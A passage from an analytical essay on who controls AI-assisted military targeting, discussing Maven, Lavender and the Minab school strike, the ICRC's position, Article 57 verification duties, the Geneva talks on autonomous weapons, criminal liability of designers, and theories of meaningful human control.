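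An operator in this workflow relies on several filters at once. The vision model affects which vehicles appear on the map, and the ranking affects which ones people review first. A summary is also a filter, although it may have no score or threshold. If a 40-page file mentions once that children use a building and the summary omits it, the reader is in the same position as an operator whose filter has discarded a target.

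Control over Maven's settings is split. The armed forces decide which databases feed it, contractors train the vision models, and Palantir adds and changes functions. It isn't publicly clear who sets the minimum score a detection needs to reach an operator, or whether a unit in the field can change it. That score is the setting the relocation claim mainly concerns, so Maven provides almost no evidence for or against the claim.

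### Barisha and Somalia

In the Barisha strike, Maven's vision models picked out Barakat's vehicle about 300 metres from al-Baghdadi's compound, where most American surveillance was focused.

The class seems to have been as plain as "vehicle". That label doesn't imply that anyone inside is hostile, so it was the commander who judged this vehicle to be a threat. On this point, Barisha fits the sufficiency claim better than Lavender does. It also fits the weak reading of the relocation claim, because the detection alerted the commander to the vehicle in the middle of a raid, with very little time to find out who was driving. A designer who has the system report more vehicles also gives the commander more decisions to make in the same few minutes.

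The only evidence that Maven had any role comes from the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book, *Project Maven*, published about seven years after the strike. The second Pentagon review, which remains unpublished, presumably covers what the commander saw on the screen and whether anyone tried to identify the men.

Shabibi also looks at Somalia, where the United States had been carrying out raids and drone strikes for more than a decade. Maven arrived at the Baledogle airbase in December 2017, with models trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Shabibi finds that civilian harm increased after Maven arrived, and finds no evidence that AI reduced it.

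This comparison is evidence against the promise that AI would make American strikes safer. If it did, the benefit was too small to outweigh whatever else was happening in Somalia at the time. But the comparison can't show that Maven caused the increase, because President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, and the number of strikes rose sharply that year. Shabibi reports that Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, described the war in Somalia as "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known ones in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan, which suggests weak oversight with or without software. American forces also made terrible mistakes there before they had Maven, including a strike in September 2016 that killed up to 22 members of friendly forces.

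More strikes can also kill more civilians even when each strike is less dangerous to them. Suppose an army carries out 20 strikes a year, and 10% of them kill civilians. Software then helps it find enough targets for 60 strikes a year, of which 5% kill civilians. The rate has halved, but the number of strikes that kill civilians has risen from two to three. Whether one blames the software for the third depends on whether one thinks the army should have carried out the extra 40 strikes. To separate these effects in Somalia, an investigator would need to know which strikes used Maven, and the military classifies that information even for Iraq and Syria.

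### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. Air Force Times cites satellite images, analysed by Amnesty International, that show a wall appearing between the two at some point between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, images showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps, but American databases still listed the site as military.

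Within two weeks, the reporting pointed to people rather than to AI, which critics had suspected immediately. Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school* reported that, according to the preliminary investigation, officers at Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, had generated the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that the strike probably reflected a kind of human error common in wartime. A Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list.

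Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, said that a fixed site like the Minab base is a "deliberate target", which analysts select long in advance. The United States has compiled its list of such targets over decades. Central Command maintains the list, and military lawyers scrutinise it. AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. The sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs for missing the school or failing to record it.

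Reporting in September again linked Maven to the strike. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review. The officials said staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. They also said some people at Central Command trusted the software too much.

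These accounts are more consistent than their headlines suggest, because there were two lists. Over many years, people built a long list of sites and wrongly labeled the school a military facility. Software then helped people choose which of those sites to hit on the first day. The false label didn't come from Maven, but Maven does seem to have helped put the school on the first-day list.

### The note that never reached the targeting staff

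Torpey writes that an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them. The analyst's notes went into a system that was not connected to the main database that targeting staff used, so the people who planned the strike never saw them. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees both that database and its delayed replacement, according to The Decoder.

So far, the worry about data sources has been that a filter will leave out targets. At Minab, a gap between databases left out evidence that a site should not be a target. The operator's screen looks normal in both cases, but the second kind of gap is far more dangerous to civilians. A target left off the list is at least safe from that list, but a school can stay on it if the evidence that would clear the school is in the wrong database.

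As far as anyone has reported, the failure to connect the two systems did more to determine what the operators knew than any threshold in Maven. But whoever failed to connect them probably had no idea that the school existed, so it would be strange to say they controlled the attack. The case strongly supports the claim that upstream choices matter, but it gives little reason to think that the people who make those choices are in control.

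### Why the reviewers did not stop the strike

In the day or two before the strike, human reviewers would have checked the targets to confirm them, according to Albergotti. If something had looked odd, common practice was to send the image to computer-vision software that compares it with others to find changes. Military experts told Albergotti that it was unclear whether anyone had requested this comparison. Reviewers who had only the old information and didn't compare new photographs with earlier ones would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military.

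That may well be fair to the reviewers, but later reporting makes it harder to excuse their superiors. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), citing three sources who spoke to CNN, says that officials bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that this contributed directly to the strike. If so, some people knew the data were unreliable, even if nobody had noticed the school.

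The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Torpey reports that this pace left less time for extra confirmation. If ten reviewers had worked twelve-hour shifts for two days, they would have had about 14 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. That is too little time for a proper intelligence assessment but enough to look up an address on a public map, which in this case would have shown a school. So the pace explains part of the failure, and the rest has more to do with what the reviewers' instructions and tools led them to check.

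Staff cuts removed another check. Across the Defense Department, the teams responsible for reducing civilian harm had shrunk by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and nobody from any of these teams reviewed the site before the missiles were launched. Whoever cut those posts raised the rate at which false candidates get through, even though they didn't set a filter in the usual sense.

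Some users expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, although it's unclear why. At Minab, people apparently took the absence of a warning as a sign that the data were sound. An operator who wrongly believes that software has already checked a record loses a reason to check it, so mistaken trust in Maven weakened review there.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the input data. But after the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly already caught some anomalies. The additions somewhat weaken the company's defence.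 Palantir may have had no duty to build such a check, but a vendor can change which mistakes an operator notices by including or omitting one.

The American proposal that commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source might not have helped. The Defense Intelligence Agency's database was a non-AI source, and a commander who checked it would have found the school listed as a military site. The commander would have needed a recent source that didn't draw on the same records, such as a new photograph.

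### Whether AI caused the Minab strike

Lawfare argues that the Defense Department is to blame for Minab, whether or not it used AI. It groups the strike with earlier American mistakes, including one in Afghanistan in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Albergotti goes further and says AI would be unlikely to make the Minab error, because software can compare far more images than people can, and that even an internet search might have found the school.

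Software could have detected that the site was a school, but Maven handled the site and reportedly recommended it as a target. A tool that can detect a playground doesn't help if nobody has set it to look for one. The September reporting also makes "humans, not AI" too simple an explanation, because part of the human failure was expecting the software to do a job it wasn't doing.

Still, the label matters more than the software. If the database had been correct, Maven would have had no military site to recommend. The false label would still have been on the list without Maven, and officers working by hand might have struck the school on the first day or a week later. AI probably raised the number of targets that a headquarters could process and gave tired people a reason to feel that somebody had checked. A slower process might have given someone more time to find the analyst's note, but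 the note had already gone unread for nearly seven years.

None of this comes from a published investigation. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had still not ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. Lawmakers said that the officer leading the investigation had submitted a first draft of the report in April and that Central Command had held it since. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the November midterm elections, and the Pentagon had announced no release date by October 23.

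The claim that the label was outdated is well supported, since several news organisations with different sources agree on it and satellite images show the school. The claim about Maven's role depends on unnamed officials who spoke to one outlet. Central Command staff have an interest in blaming the software, and Palantir has an interest in blaming the data. The unpublished report is the obvious place to check how much of each account is true.

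### Who made the choices

| | Lavender | Barisha | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Israeli military intelligence | American surveillance video | Defense Intelligence Agency data, years out of date |
| Classes | Military data scientists, who included civil defence workers | Pentagon and contractors | Analysts who listed the site as military |
| Threshold or cut in numbers | Intelligence officers, under pressure from superiors | Not public | No known score; a plan to hit over 1,000 targets in a day |
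| What operators had | A marked name and very little time | A vehicle detected during a raid | A site listed as military and recommended by Maven |
| Main evidence | Six unnamed officers; the military denies it | A 2026 book and a survivor's account | Unnamed officials, news reports and satellite images |

Most of the people in this table work for a state. That partly supports the relocation claim, because it shows that people other than the operator decide what reaches the screen. But "designer" suggests someone at a software company, and the most damaging choices here were a loose definition of a militant, a threshold lowered to meet a demand for targets, and a database that nobody corrected. Officers or officials could have reversed all three without writing any code.

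The reporting may be skewed, though, because intelligence officers and Pentagon officials tell journalists about the decisions they saw. They would probably never mention an engineer's choice about training images, or a default threshold that a contractor shipped and nobody changed. Maven's thresholds are left blank in the table, and the people who set them could work for a vendor.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

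One vendor, Anthropic, did try to limit the American military's use of its model. It asked for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions, as The Next Web (2026) recounts in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

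There are reasonable arguments for and against letting a vendor set such terms. The company has tested its model and may know better than any customer where it fails, and a buyer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. On the other hand, voters can remove a government that fights badly, but they have no such power over a software company. A commander also needs to know that a tool will keep working even if its maker comes to disapprove of the operation.

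Anthropic's terms would not have restricted most filtered targeting, because a ban on autonomous weapons doesn't cover decision-support systems. Claude could have kept summarising documents inside Maven while officers kept approving the targets. The ban would have preserved the human approval that the sufficiency claim relies on, but it would not have changed what the approving officers see.

Anthropic also seems to have known little about how its model was being used. Its chief executive told Bloomberg that he did not know if or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran, according to Amnesty International USA. He pointed to the human who makes the final targeting decision. A designer who doesn't know whether its model was used in an attack can hardly have controlled the attack, however much training influenced the model's answers.

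The government nevertheless treated that influence as dangerous, and in September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority agreed that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). A month earlier, a federal court in California had found a parallel designation under a different law to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear its case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

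The ruling concerns what a vendor could do and is not a finding that Anthropic had steered any attack. But it makes the sufficiency claim harder to defend on the government's behalf. If an operator's review were enough to keep control with that operator, a vendor's influence over the model would matter much less, because a bad recommendation does no harm until somebody accepts it. The government can answer that a vendor could also switch the model off or make it leave out targets, and that an operator can't approve a target that never appears. That is a good answer, and it is also the main argument for the relocation claim.

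## Who must judge that a target is lawful: the ICRC position and the rules of attack

Commanders had a legal duty to check their targets long before software proposed any. The main rule is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires "those who plan or decide upon" an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is a military objective, and not a civilian, a civilian object or something under special protection, such as a hospital. The United States and Israel haven't joined the Protocol, but Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that the duty is also a rule of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

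Defenders of the sufficiency claim can cite this rule, because the person who decides on an attack in filtered targeting is normally an operator. But the operator may still not control the attack, because people can have a legal duty that they lack the means to perform. Whether operators have the means depends largely on how much of the checking a filter has already done.

### Who plans or decides upon an attack

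When states negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s, Switzerland and Austria thought the duty could realistically bind only senior commanders. Most states now read it more broadly. The British military manual applies the duty to everyone from commanders-in-chief to a single soldier who opens fire on their own initiative. Its test is whether the person has any discretion over how the attack proceeds, and an operator who can reject candidate targets has some discretion.

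Designers differ in how much they take part in planning an attack. An engineer who trained a vehicle detector two years earlier has no discretion over the attack and probably doesn't know about it. But suppose a commander wants forty targets by midnight, and an officer on the planning staff lowers the threshold until the list is long enough, much as one of Abraham's sources described with Lavender. That officer has discretion over which people the operators will consider for a particular set of attacks, and so seems to have taken part in planning them.

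It is harder to say whether Article 57 covers an officer who sets one default threshold for a whole campaign. NATO's "target selection standards" are similar. They set criteria such as an object's minimum size and how accurately sensors must locate it, before anyone has a particular target in view. The more natural reading is that people who write such standards aren't planning an attack, because nobody can verify "the objectives to be attacked" before there are any. So Article 57 can cover designers, but those it covers will mostly be officers working close to an operation, and it hardly applies to vendors.

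### How certain the attacker has to be

One of the ICRC's drafts of the rule required attackers to ensure that their targets were military objectives. States rejected that as unrealistic and instead required attackers to do what is feasible, meaning what is practically possible in the circumstances, given both humanitarian and military considerations. For example, an army may take into account the danger to its own scouts or a shortage of drones.

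States disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful after trying to verify it. Norway's manual requires only that the target is more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires an honest belief based on more than speculation. Under the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, even slight doubt obliges the attacker to look for more information, a standard many lawyers think no army could meet. Sari thinks the required certainty varies with the military advantage at stake and the danger of a misidentification.

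The reliability of an approval depends on the filter as well as the operator's care. In the earlier worked example, about 92% of the objects the operator approves under the strict threshold are real targets, but only 63% are under the loose threshold, even though the operator takes the same care. The first figure might count as reasonable certainty, while the second would meet only the Norwegian standard. To notice the difference, the operator would have to know how many civilian objects the filter lets through, and would have to get that number from whoever tested the filter.

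Under the strict threshold, 55% of the candidates are real targets before any review. A legal adviser who took "more likely than not" literally could therefore approve the whole list without reading it. The duty to do everything feasible to verify targets forbids this, because reading the list is feasible.

Courts also look for evidence about the specific target rather than the average accuracy of a list. In the *Strugar* case, about the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the Yugoslavia tribunal looked for credible intelligence on the particular target and found none. The possibility that enemy forces were inside the walls wasn't enough. Israel's Supreme Court, ruling on targeted killings in 2006, required thoroughly verified information about the individual's identity and activity. Under that standard, it's hard to see how an officer could rely on a 90% accuracy figure for a list of 37,000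 names. Officers using Lavender reportedly added a check that the target was a man, but under the American law of war manual, being a man of military age isn't by itself a sufficient basis for attack.

### Evidence that never reaches the attacker

Under the law, attackers are judged on the information they had or could reasonably have obtained. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that planners necessarily base their decisions on all the sources reasonably available to them at the time.

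This is fair to individuals, but it means that the less evidence designers make available, the less an operator has to check in order to do everything feasible. If the note that would clear a building is in an unconnected database, as at Minab, the person approving the strike may have broken no rule, and whoever failed to connect the databases wasn't planning an attack. Items that a filter discards may be on the same server as the target list, but it's debatable whether they are "reasonably available" to someone with no time to open them.

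Part of the responsibility may lie with commanders and states. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia concluded that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct forces to use it properly. Kimberley Trapp, a lawyer whose work Sari cites, argues that states have a duty to build up their ability to gather information in proportion to their resources. If they are right, an army could breach its duty of precaution by running a bad filter or leaving two databases unconnected. The breach would be the commander's or the state's, not the engineer's. Neither view has the authority of a court judgment.

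The targets a filter misses also matter in law. Article 57 also requires attackers choosing between military objectives of similar advantage to pick the one likely to endanger civilians least. Suppose a filter lists a weapons store beside a market and discards an equally useful one in open country. The operator sees only the first store and so has no choice to make. Nobody seems to break the rule, although a better filter would have spared the market. Here the designer's settings change what the law requires of the operator, which supports the weak reading of the relocation claim.

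### The ICRC position

In its April 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC says that machines may carry out technical tasks, but the humans using them must comply with the law. It also says that a human must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for it.

The ICRC accepts that careful use of these tools can speed up analysis, make it more complete and help to protect civilians. Some states already use computers to estimate how many civilians an attack would kill, and commanders treat the estimate as one source among several. The ICRC also recommends that forces fighting in cities consult open online sources about where civilians are, and it thinks AI could help to collect them. But it says that an output may only inform the legal judgement, not replace it, and it calls someone who attacks solely on the basis of an output a "human rubber stamp".

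The word "solely" could leave a loophole, because an operator might read a score, glance at a map that the same software generated, and claim to have used two sources. The ICRC mostly closes this loophole elsewhere in the submission by requiring users to check outputs against all other reasonably available intelligence. That requirement is stricter than the proposed American rule, which a single non-AI source would satisfy.

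An annex to the submission lists sixteen recommendations for decision-support systems. Some are for "users", who include commanders and anyone else who orders a system's use. Others are for "developers", meaning everyone who designs, develops or programs the system. An officer who sets a threshold could be either. The table sorts the recommendations that concern targeting.

| Addressed to | What the ICRC recommends | Why the operator depends on it |
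|---|---|---|
| Developers | Interfaces that don't overwhelm users, let them challenge an output, and show how current the data are and how much weight they carry | An operator has little reason to question a record without knowing its age |
| Developers | Tests with realistic civilians, enemy deception and human users; new tests after changes or poor results; a record of the limits of testing | An operator needs to know when the filter tends to be wrong |
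| Developers and users | Reliable and representative datasets, including data on civilians; measures against bias | Missing data leave no trace on the screen |
| Users and armed forces | Use only for suitable and tested tasks; training; checks against other sources; deliberate pauses; reviews after attacks | Training, time and other sources make a real check possible |
| States | Legal reviews; doctrine and procedures | They determine which filters an operator works with, and under what orders |

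The ICRC uses "should" for everything it asks of developers alone, but it says that users "must" assess information from all reasonably available sources and that states "must" conduct certain legal reviews. The firmer wording for users and states fits existing law, which binds armed forces and their states much more directly than it binds software companies.

The ICRC therefore leaves the legal decision with the user, although developers must provide much of what the user needs to decide well. If they do this badly, the user has the same duty but will find it harder to perform. The ICRC says users should first ask whether to use such a system at all, and should have a process for suspending one with unresolved problems. But a headquarters normally makes those decisions, and an operator on shift may only be able to reject candidate targets one at a time.

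Under the recommendation on pauses, which the ICRC calls "tactical patience", armies would slow down at certain points to leave time for deliberation. That would protect operators from the worst time pressure, but it conflicts with the main reason armies buy these systems. Surprisingly, the annex has no recommendation on thresholds, although the advice on re-testing a modified system could cover some changes to them.

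### What a target profile can't settle

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, an October 2025 position paper reissued in 2026, does not cover decision-support systems, but its account of target profiles helps explain filters. General profiles, such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle, work best for things that are military by nature, like warships and missiles.

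Many other objects are lawful targets only because of how someone uses them, such as a house that serves as a command post. The ICRC thinks that recognising these objects depends on subtle cues from the context, which a general profile handles badly. People are even harder to classify because their legal status can change quickly. A fighter who surrenders is no longer a lawful target, but surrendering doesn't change the fighter's phone records.

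A filter's profile has the same weakness, but an operator can make up for some of it. The ICRC wants the user of an autonomous weapon to assess in advance every strike it might make, wherever and whenever it is active, because the user won't know the specific target. An operator reviewing candidates sees the specific target and can judge its context. The operator therefore has much more legal judgement left to make when a filter looks for people or ordinary buildings than when it looks for tanks. Lavender picked out people, the kind of target that needs the most judgement, and its operators had twenty seconds to review each one.

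### Who performs each part of verification

Sari divides target verification into four activities. The first three are gathering information about a possible target, assessing how reliable that information is, and deciding whether the target is a military objective in law. The fourth is individuation, which means confirming that the person or object about to be attacked is the one that was checked earlier.

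Sari applies this division to autonomous weapons, including one modelled on the Harpy, an Israeli munition that flies to a set area, circles while scanning for radar signals, compares any it detects with a stored library and dives onto a match. Humans decide before launch that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets. After launch, the munition gathers information, determines whether a signal matches and selects the particular radar. A filtered list nearly reverses this split, because software does much of the gathering while people are supposed to decide whether each candidate is a lawful target and confirm its identity.

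An operator can get more information by requesting another drone flight or a report from someone on the ground. Denmark's manual calls for several types of information, preferably independent of each other. Software can make evidence look more independent than it is. According to reports that Sari cites, Israel's Habsora system cross-references phone, image and location data before it raises an alert, for example by checking that a flagged phone is at a particular address. If the phone has a new owner who lives there, the check will succeed even though the target is wrong.

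Operators depend most on designers when assessing reliability. The first feasible precaution listed in the American law of war manual is to review the accuracy and reliability of the supporting information. A score of 0.92 measures how closely some data match a profile, but not whether the data are six years old or whether the enemy planted them. To judge that, an operator needs dates, sources and test results, and may be unable to get them if the interface leaves them out. Sari considers this quality control hard to automate because it depends on judging how credible a source is.

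A filter's labels can already contain the legal decision, even though that decision looks more like the operator's own. The label "Hamas operative", unlike "vehicle", seems to settle whether the target is lawful. If the people who chose the training data counted civil defence workers as operatives, they made a legal mistake during a technical task. The operator will repeat that mistake unless they ask what this particular person is supposed to have done.

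Individuation often falls to someone who acts after the operator, such as a pilot or drone crew. In NATO's procedures, positive identification comes immediately before the attack, and Sari argues that the duty to verify isn't complete until then. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, too, a target's place on an approved list doesn't discharge the duty. Even a careful approval can go out of date, so someone has to check the target again before the strike. This is a problem for the sufficiency claim regardless of the designers' role.

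An operator can contribute to all four activities given a day, a second source and a record of where the data came from, but can do hardly any of them in twenty seconds.

Dividing up the work of selecting targets isn't new. NATO's political council approves the types of target that planners may consider, and analysts, lawyers and commanders narrow the candidates from there. The law has long placed the duty on planners and deciders who relied on other people's selections. But those people mostly worked inside the same chain of command, and a planner with doubts could call them and ask why something was on the list.

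### Whether a machine may do the legal part

The ICRC and Sari disagree about how much of verification humans can delegate to machines. In the ICRC's view, humans can't leave it to a machine to determine whether an attack is lawful, so a person who uses an autonomous weapon has to determine this before activating it.

Sari objects that the duty concerns a specific target, and that there isn't one yet at activation. If only humans may verify targets, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, which neither the ICRC nor most states believe. Sari would instead drop the absolute ban on delegation and ask whether a machine performs each part of the duty well enough. On this reading, Article 57 determines who must make sure the work is done and lets them use machines to do it.

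The dilemma is weaker in some cases. If a commander sends an anti-radar weapon over a stretch of sea where the only matching radars are on enemy warships, the commander has arguably checked every possible target in advance. This is why the ICRC wants strict limits on the area, duration and types of target. Sari could reply that knowing about the whole group isn't the same as verifying one ship, but the practical difference in such a case seems small.

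A filtered list gives a human a specific candidate to examine, which removes most of the difficulty. The ICRC and Sari disagree again if an army wants to reduce the human's role. The ICRC's principle forbids handing over the legal decision. Sari thinks humans must do the checking when this is feasible and they would do it more reliably than the machine, all else being equal. On Sari's view, an army could argue for a smaller human role because its hurried operators mostly agree with the filter and add delay without adding accuracy.

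Under that argument, an army would benefit from giving its operators too little time. Their review achieves less when their working conditions are worse, which makes it easier to show that the machine does as well without them. An army that relied on Sari's test would at least have to compare the filter with operators who had reasonable time and evidence. The ICRC's firmer rule avoids the problem, but it requires a human decision even where a machine would make fewer mistakes.

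The ICRC's distinction between technical tasks and legal determinations is also hard to apply. Sari points out that matching sensor data to a profile at a set confidence threshold is already part of verifying a target, and involves questions of both fact and law. A designer who chooses the profile and the threshold therefore makes part of the legal determination.

### Legal reviews and the American directive

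International law applies to designers mainly through the states that buy or build their systems. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances.

It's uncertain whether a targeting filter counts as a weapon. American and Australian definitions, among others, depend on whether something is meant to injure people or damage things, and a program that produces a list does neither by itself. The ICRC avoids this problem by treating systems that influence how armies use their weapons as part of the "method" of warfare. It says that states must review a decision-support system that forms part of a weapon system or of the process in which they expect to use one. It also wants states to consider reviewing all decision-support systems involved in decisions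 to use force, "at a minimum as a matter of policy or good practice". That wording suggests the law may not clearly require the broader reviews.

The ICRC also wants a new review whenever a state uses a system in a new way or modifies it so that its function or effects change. Lowering a threshold can change a system's effects enough to require a new review, since in the worked example it led to ten times as many wrongly approved civilian objects.

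But no lawyer can properly review a system between an afternoon briefing and that night's strikes. It would be more practical to review a range of thresholds in advance and forbid officers to go outside it, even when they run short of targets. Vendors' updates need a similar rule. A notice on the website of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes procurement as the phase when states conduct legal reviews and specify how humans and machines will interact. If a contract lets the vendor replace the model at will, the state may use software that its lawyers never reviewed.

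US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 regulates autonomy in weapons. Its January 2023 version, which Sari quotes, defines an autonomous weapon much as the ICRC does. A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets "that have been selected by an operator".

Suppose an operator approves a truck from a filter's list and a missile then strikes it. The directive classes the missile as semi-autonomous because an operator selected the target. The classification is the same whether the operator chose the truck from hours of video or from a list of one. The directive's categories therefore depend on an assumption close to the sufficiency claim. That assumption is harder to accept if selection is a long process of narrowing, as Sari describes it, because a filter may have done most of the narrowing before the operator saw anything.

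### The Geneva talks

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for about ten years. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted a report by consensus, according to a transcript from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report sets out "elements of an instrument". The experts' mandate left open whether that instrument would be a binding treaty. The elements include a requirement for human control and judgement, measures to reduce risk throughout a system's life, and provisions on responsibility.

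The June 2026 draft, which Sari quotes, probably doesn't cover targeting filters. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operating it, and a filter that only produces a list can't engage a target. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained shortly before the experts adopted the final report that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function.

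In 2019 the experts wrote of "identification, selection or engagement", which could cover a system that performed only one of these functions. A 2024 draft used "and/or" between the first two, and the June 2026 draft uses "and", so a system must perform all three. Sari thinks the main merit of "and" is that it keeps decision-support systems, and missiles that merely carry out a human's choice, outside the definition. Sari also accepts as valid the objection that an army could escape the definition by adding a person who approves whatever the machine proposes.

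The chair's explanation may narrow that loophole for systems that include a weapon. A system falls outside the definition if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the specific targets, such as a particular formation they identified, but not if they chose only a category and the system picks the targets within it. Suppose a filter nominates forty vehicles, an officer approves them all with one click, and drones fly off to attack them. On the sufficiency claim, the officer determined the forty targets. A supporter of the relocation claim would say the officer merely accepted a selection the software and its designers had made. The chair did not say how closely someone must look at a target to have determined it.

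In a working paper for the experts' last session, the ICRC (2026) supported a draft requirement that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Unfortunately, the requirement seems to cover only systems that can fire. An operator reviewing a filter's candidates would also benefit if the filter had these qualities.

States also disagree about what the text they agreed to means. Türkiye said that it creates no new legal obligations and that its references to control don't mean constant direct human control, according to the United Nations transcript. Russia accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to choose its own methods, and it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and it called for negotiations on a protocol, according to the United Nations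 record.

According to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), the convention's 128 member states could not agree in November on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. The legal status of any future instrument therefore remains open. In the same week, the ICRC warned in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) that states must act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. But even a binding treaty that used the June definition would probably not have applied to Lavender or to Maven's list of recommended targets.

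### Whether a designer could be guilty of a war crime

Failing to verify a target isn't automatically a crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. In the *Ntaganda* case, which Sari cites, the court explained that directing an attack means selecting the intended target and deciding on the attack. An engineer at a vendor doesn't select the target or decide on the attack.

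A prosecutor might instead accuse the engineer of assisting someone else's crime, but there probably wasn't a crime if the operator honestly mistook a farmer for a fighter, however careless the engineer was. The Rome Statute also requires the person who assists to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime. A vendor whose filter passes on 5% of civilian objects knows that some civilians will reach the list, but expects an operator to remove them and would presumably rather sell a filter that made fewer mistakes. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness, which would be easier to prove than purpose, in some cases of attacks on civilians, but a prosecutor would still have to connect the engineer's recklessness to a particular attack.

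The time and the number of people between a model's training and a strike make that connection difficult. Two years may pass, during which the vendor may release several new versions and an officer may change the threshold. Other people then approve the target and fire the missile. A defence lawyer can point to each of these later steps. The June draft from Geneva says that individuals remain responsible for their decisions and that this should apply across a weapon's entire life cycle, but that statement can't establish the intent that a conviction requires.

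These obstacles are smaller for designers who serve in the military. An officer who orders a data team to list rescue workers as militants, knowing that they are civilians and wanting the army to attack them, has the intent and may be only a few days and one or two subordinates away from the strikes. Abraham's source described a loose use of the term "Hamas operative", which is far less than knowingly listing civilians for attack. A vendor's manager commands no forces, but military commanders can also be guilty under the Rome Statute if they knew or should have known that forces under their control were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to stop them.

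States are easier to hold responsible, at least in principle. A state is responsible for violations of IHL by its armed forces even if no one proves criminal intent, and it can't avoid that responsibility by blaming the company that supplied the filter.

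## Whether shaping a filter amounts to controlling an attack

Establishing who is legally responsible for an attack doesn't establish who controlled it, because a state can be responsible for an attack that nobody in its government knew about. There is little doubt that designers shape what operators see, and the relocation claim is that designers therefore control the attacks that follow. That inference needs an argument, because people often shape an outcome without controlling it.

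### Influence and control

Someone influences an attack if it would have gone differently had they acted differently. A man who gives his old phone to a cousin influences the attack that later kills the cousin, but he doesn't control it. Whoever left the intelligence databases unconnected likewise influenced the Minab strike without controlling it.

A person in control also knows roughly what a choice will lead to, and can get a different result by choosing differently. A lorry driver controls where the lorry goes, while a crew that digs up the road only influences its route.

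Making the final decision doesn't prove control either. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes how a system can shape people's judgement by redistributing their attention, confidence and responsibility, while leaving the final decision to them. A designer may influence an operator's judgement in this way without having formed any judgement about the attack.

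### Tracking and tracing

The best-known philosophical theory of meaningful human control allows that designers can supply that control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from work on free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold people responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper extends this idea from a single mind to people working through machines and proposes two necessary conditions for human control, called tracking and tracing.

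Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts on which those reasons depend, so it would behave differently if those facts were different. One image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It classified its photographs correctly, but it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf, so it wasn't tracking the difference between the animals.

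For a filter that looks for rocket launchers, tracking requires that the system would treat a lorry as a target if it carried rockets, but not if it carried pipes. Missing a launcher violates the first condition, and approving a false candidate violates the second.

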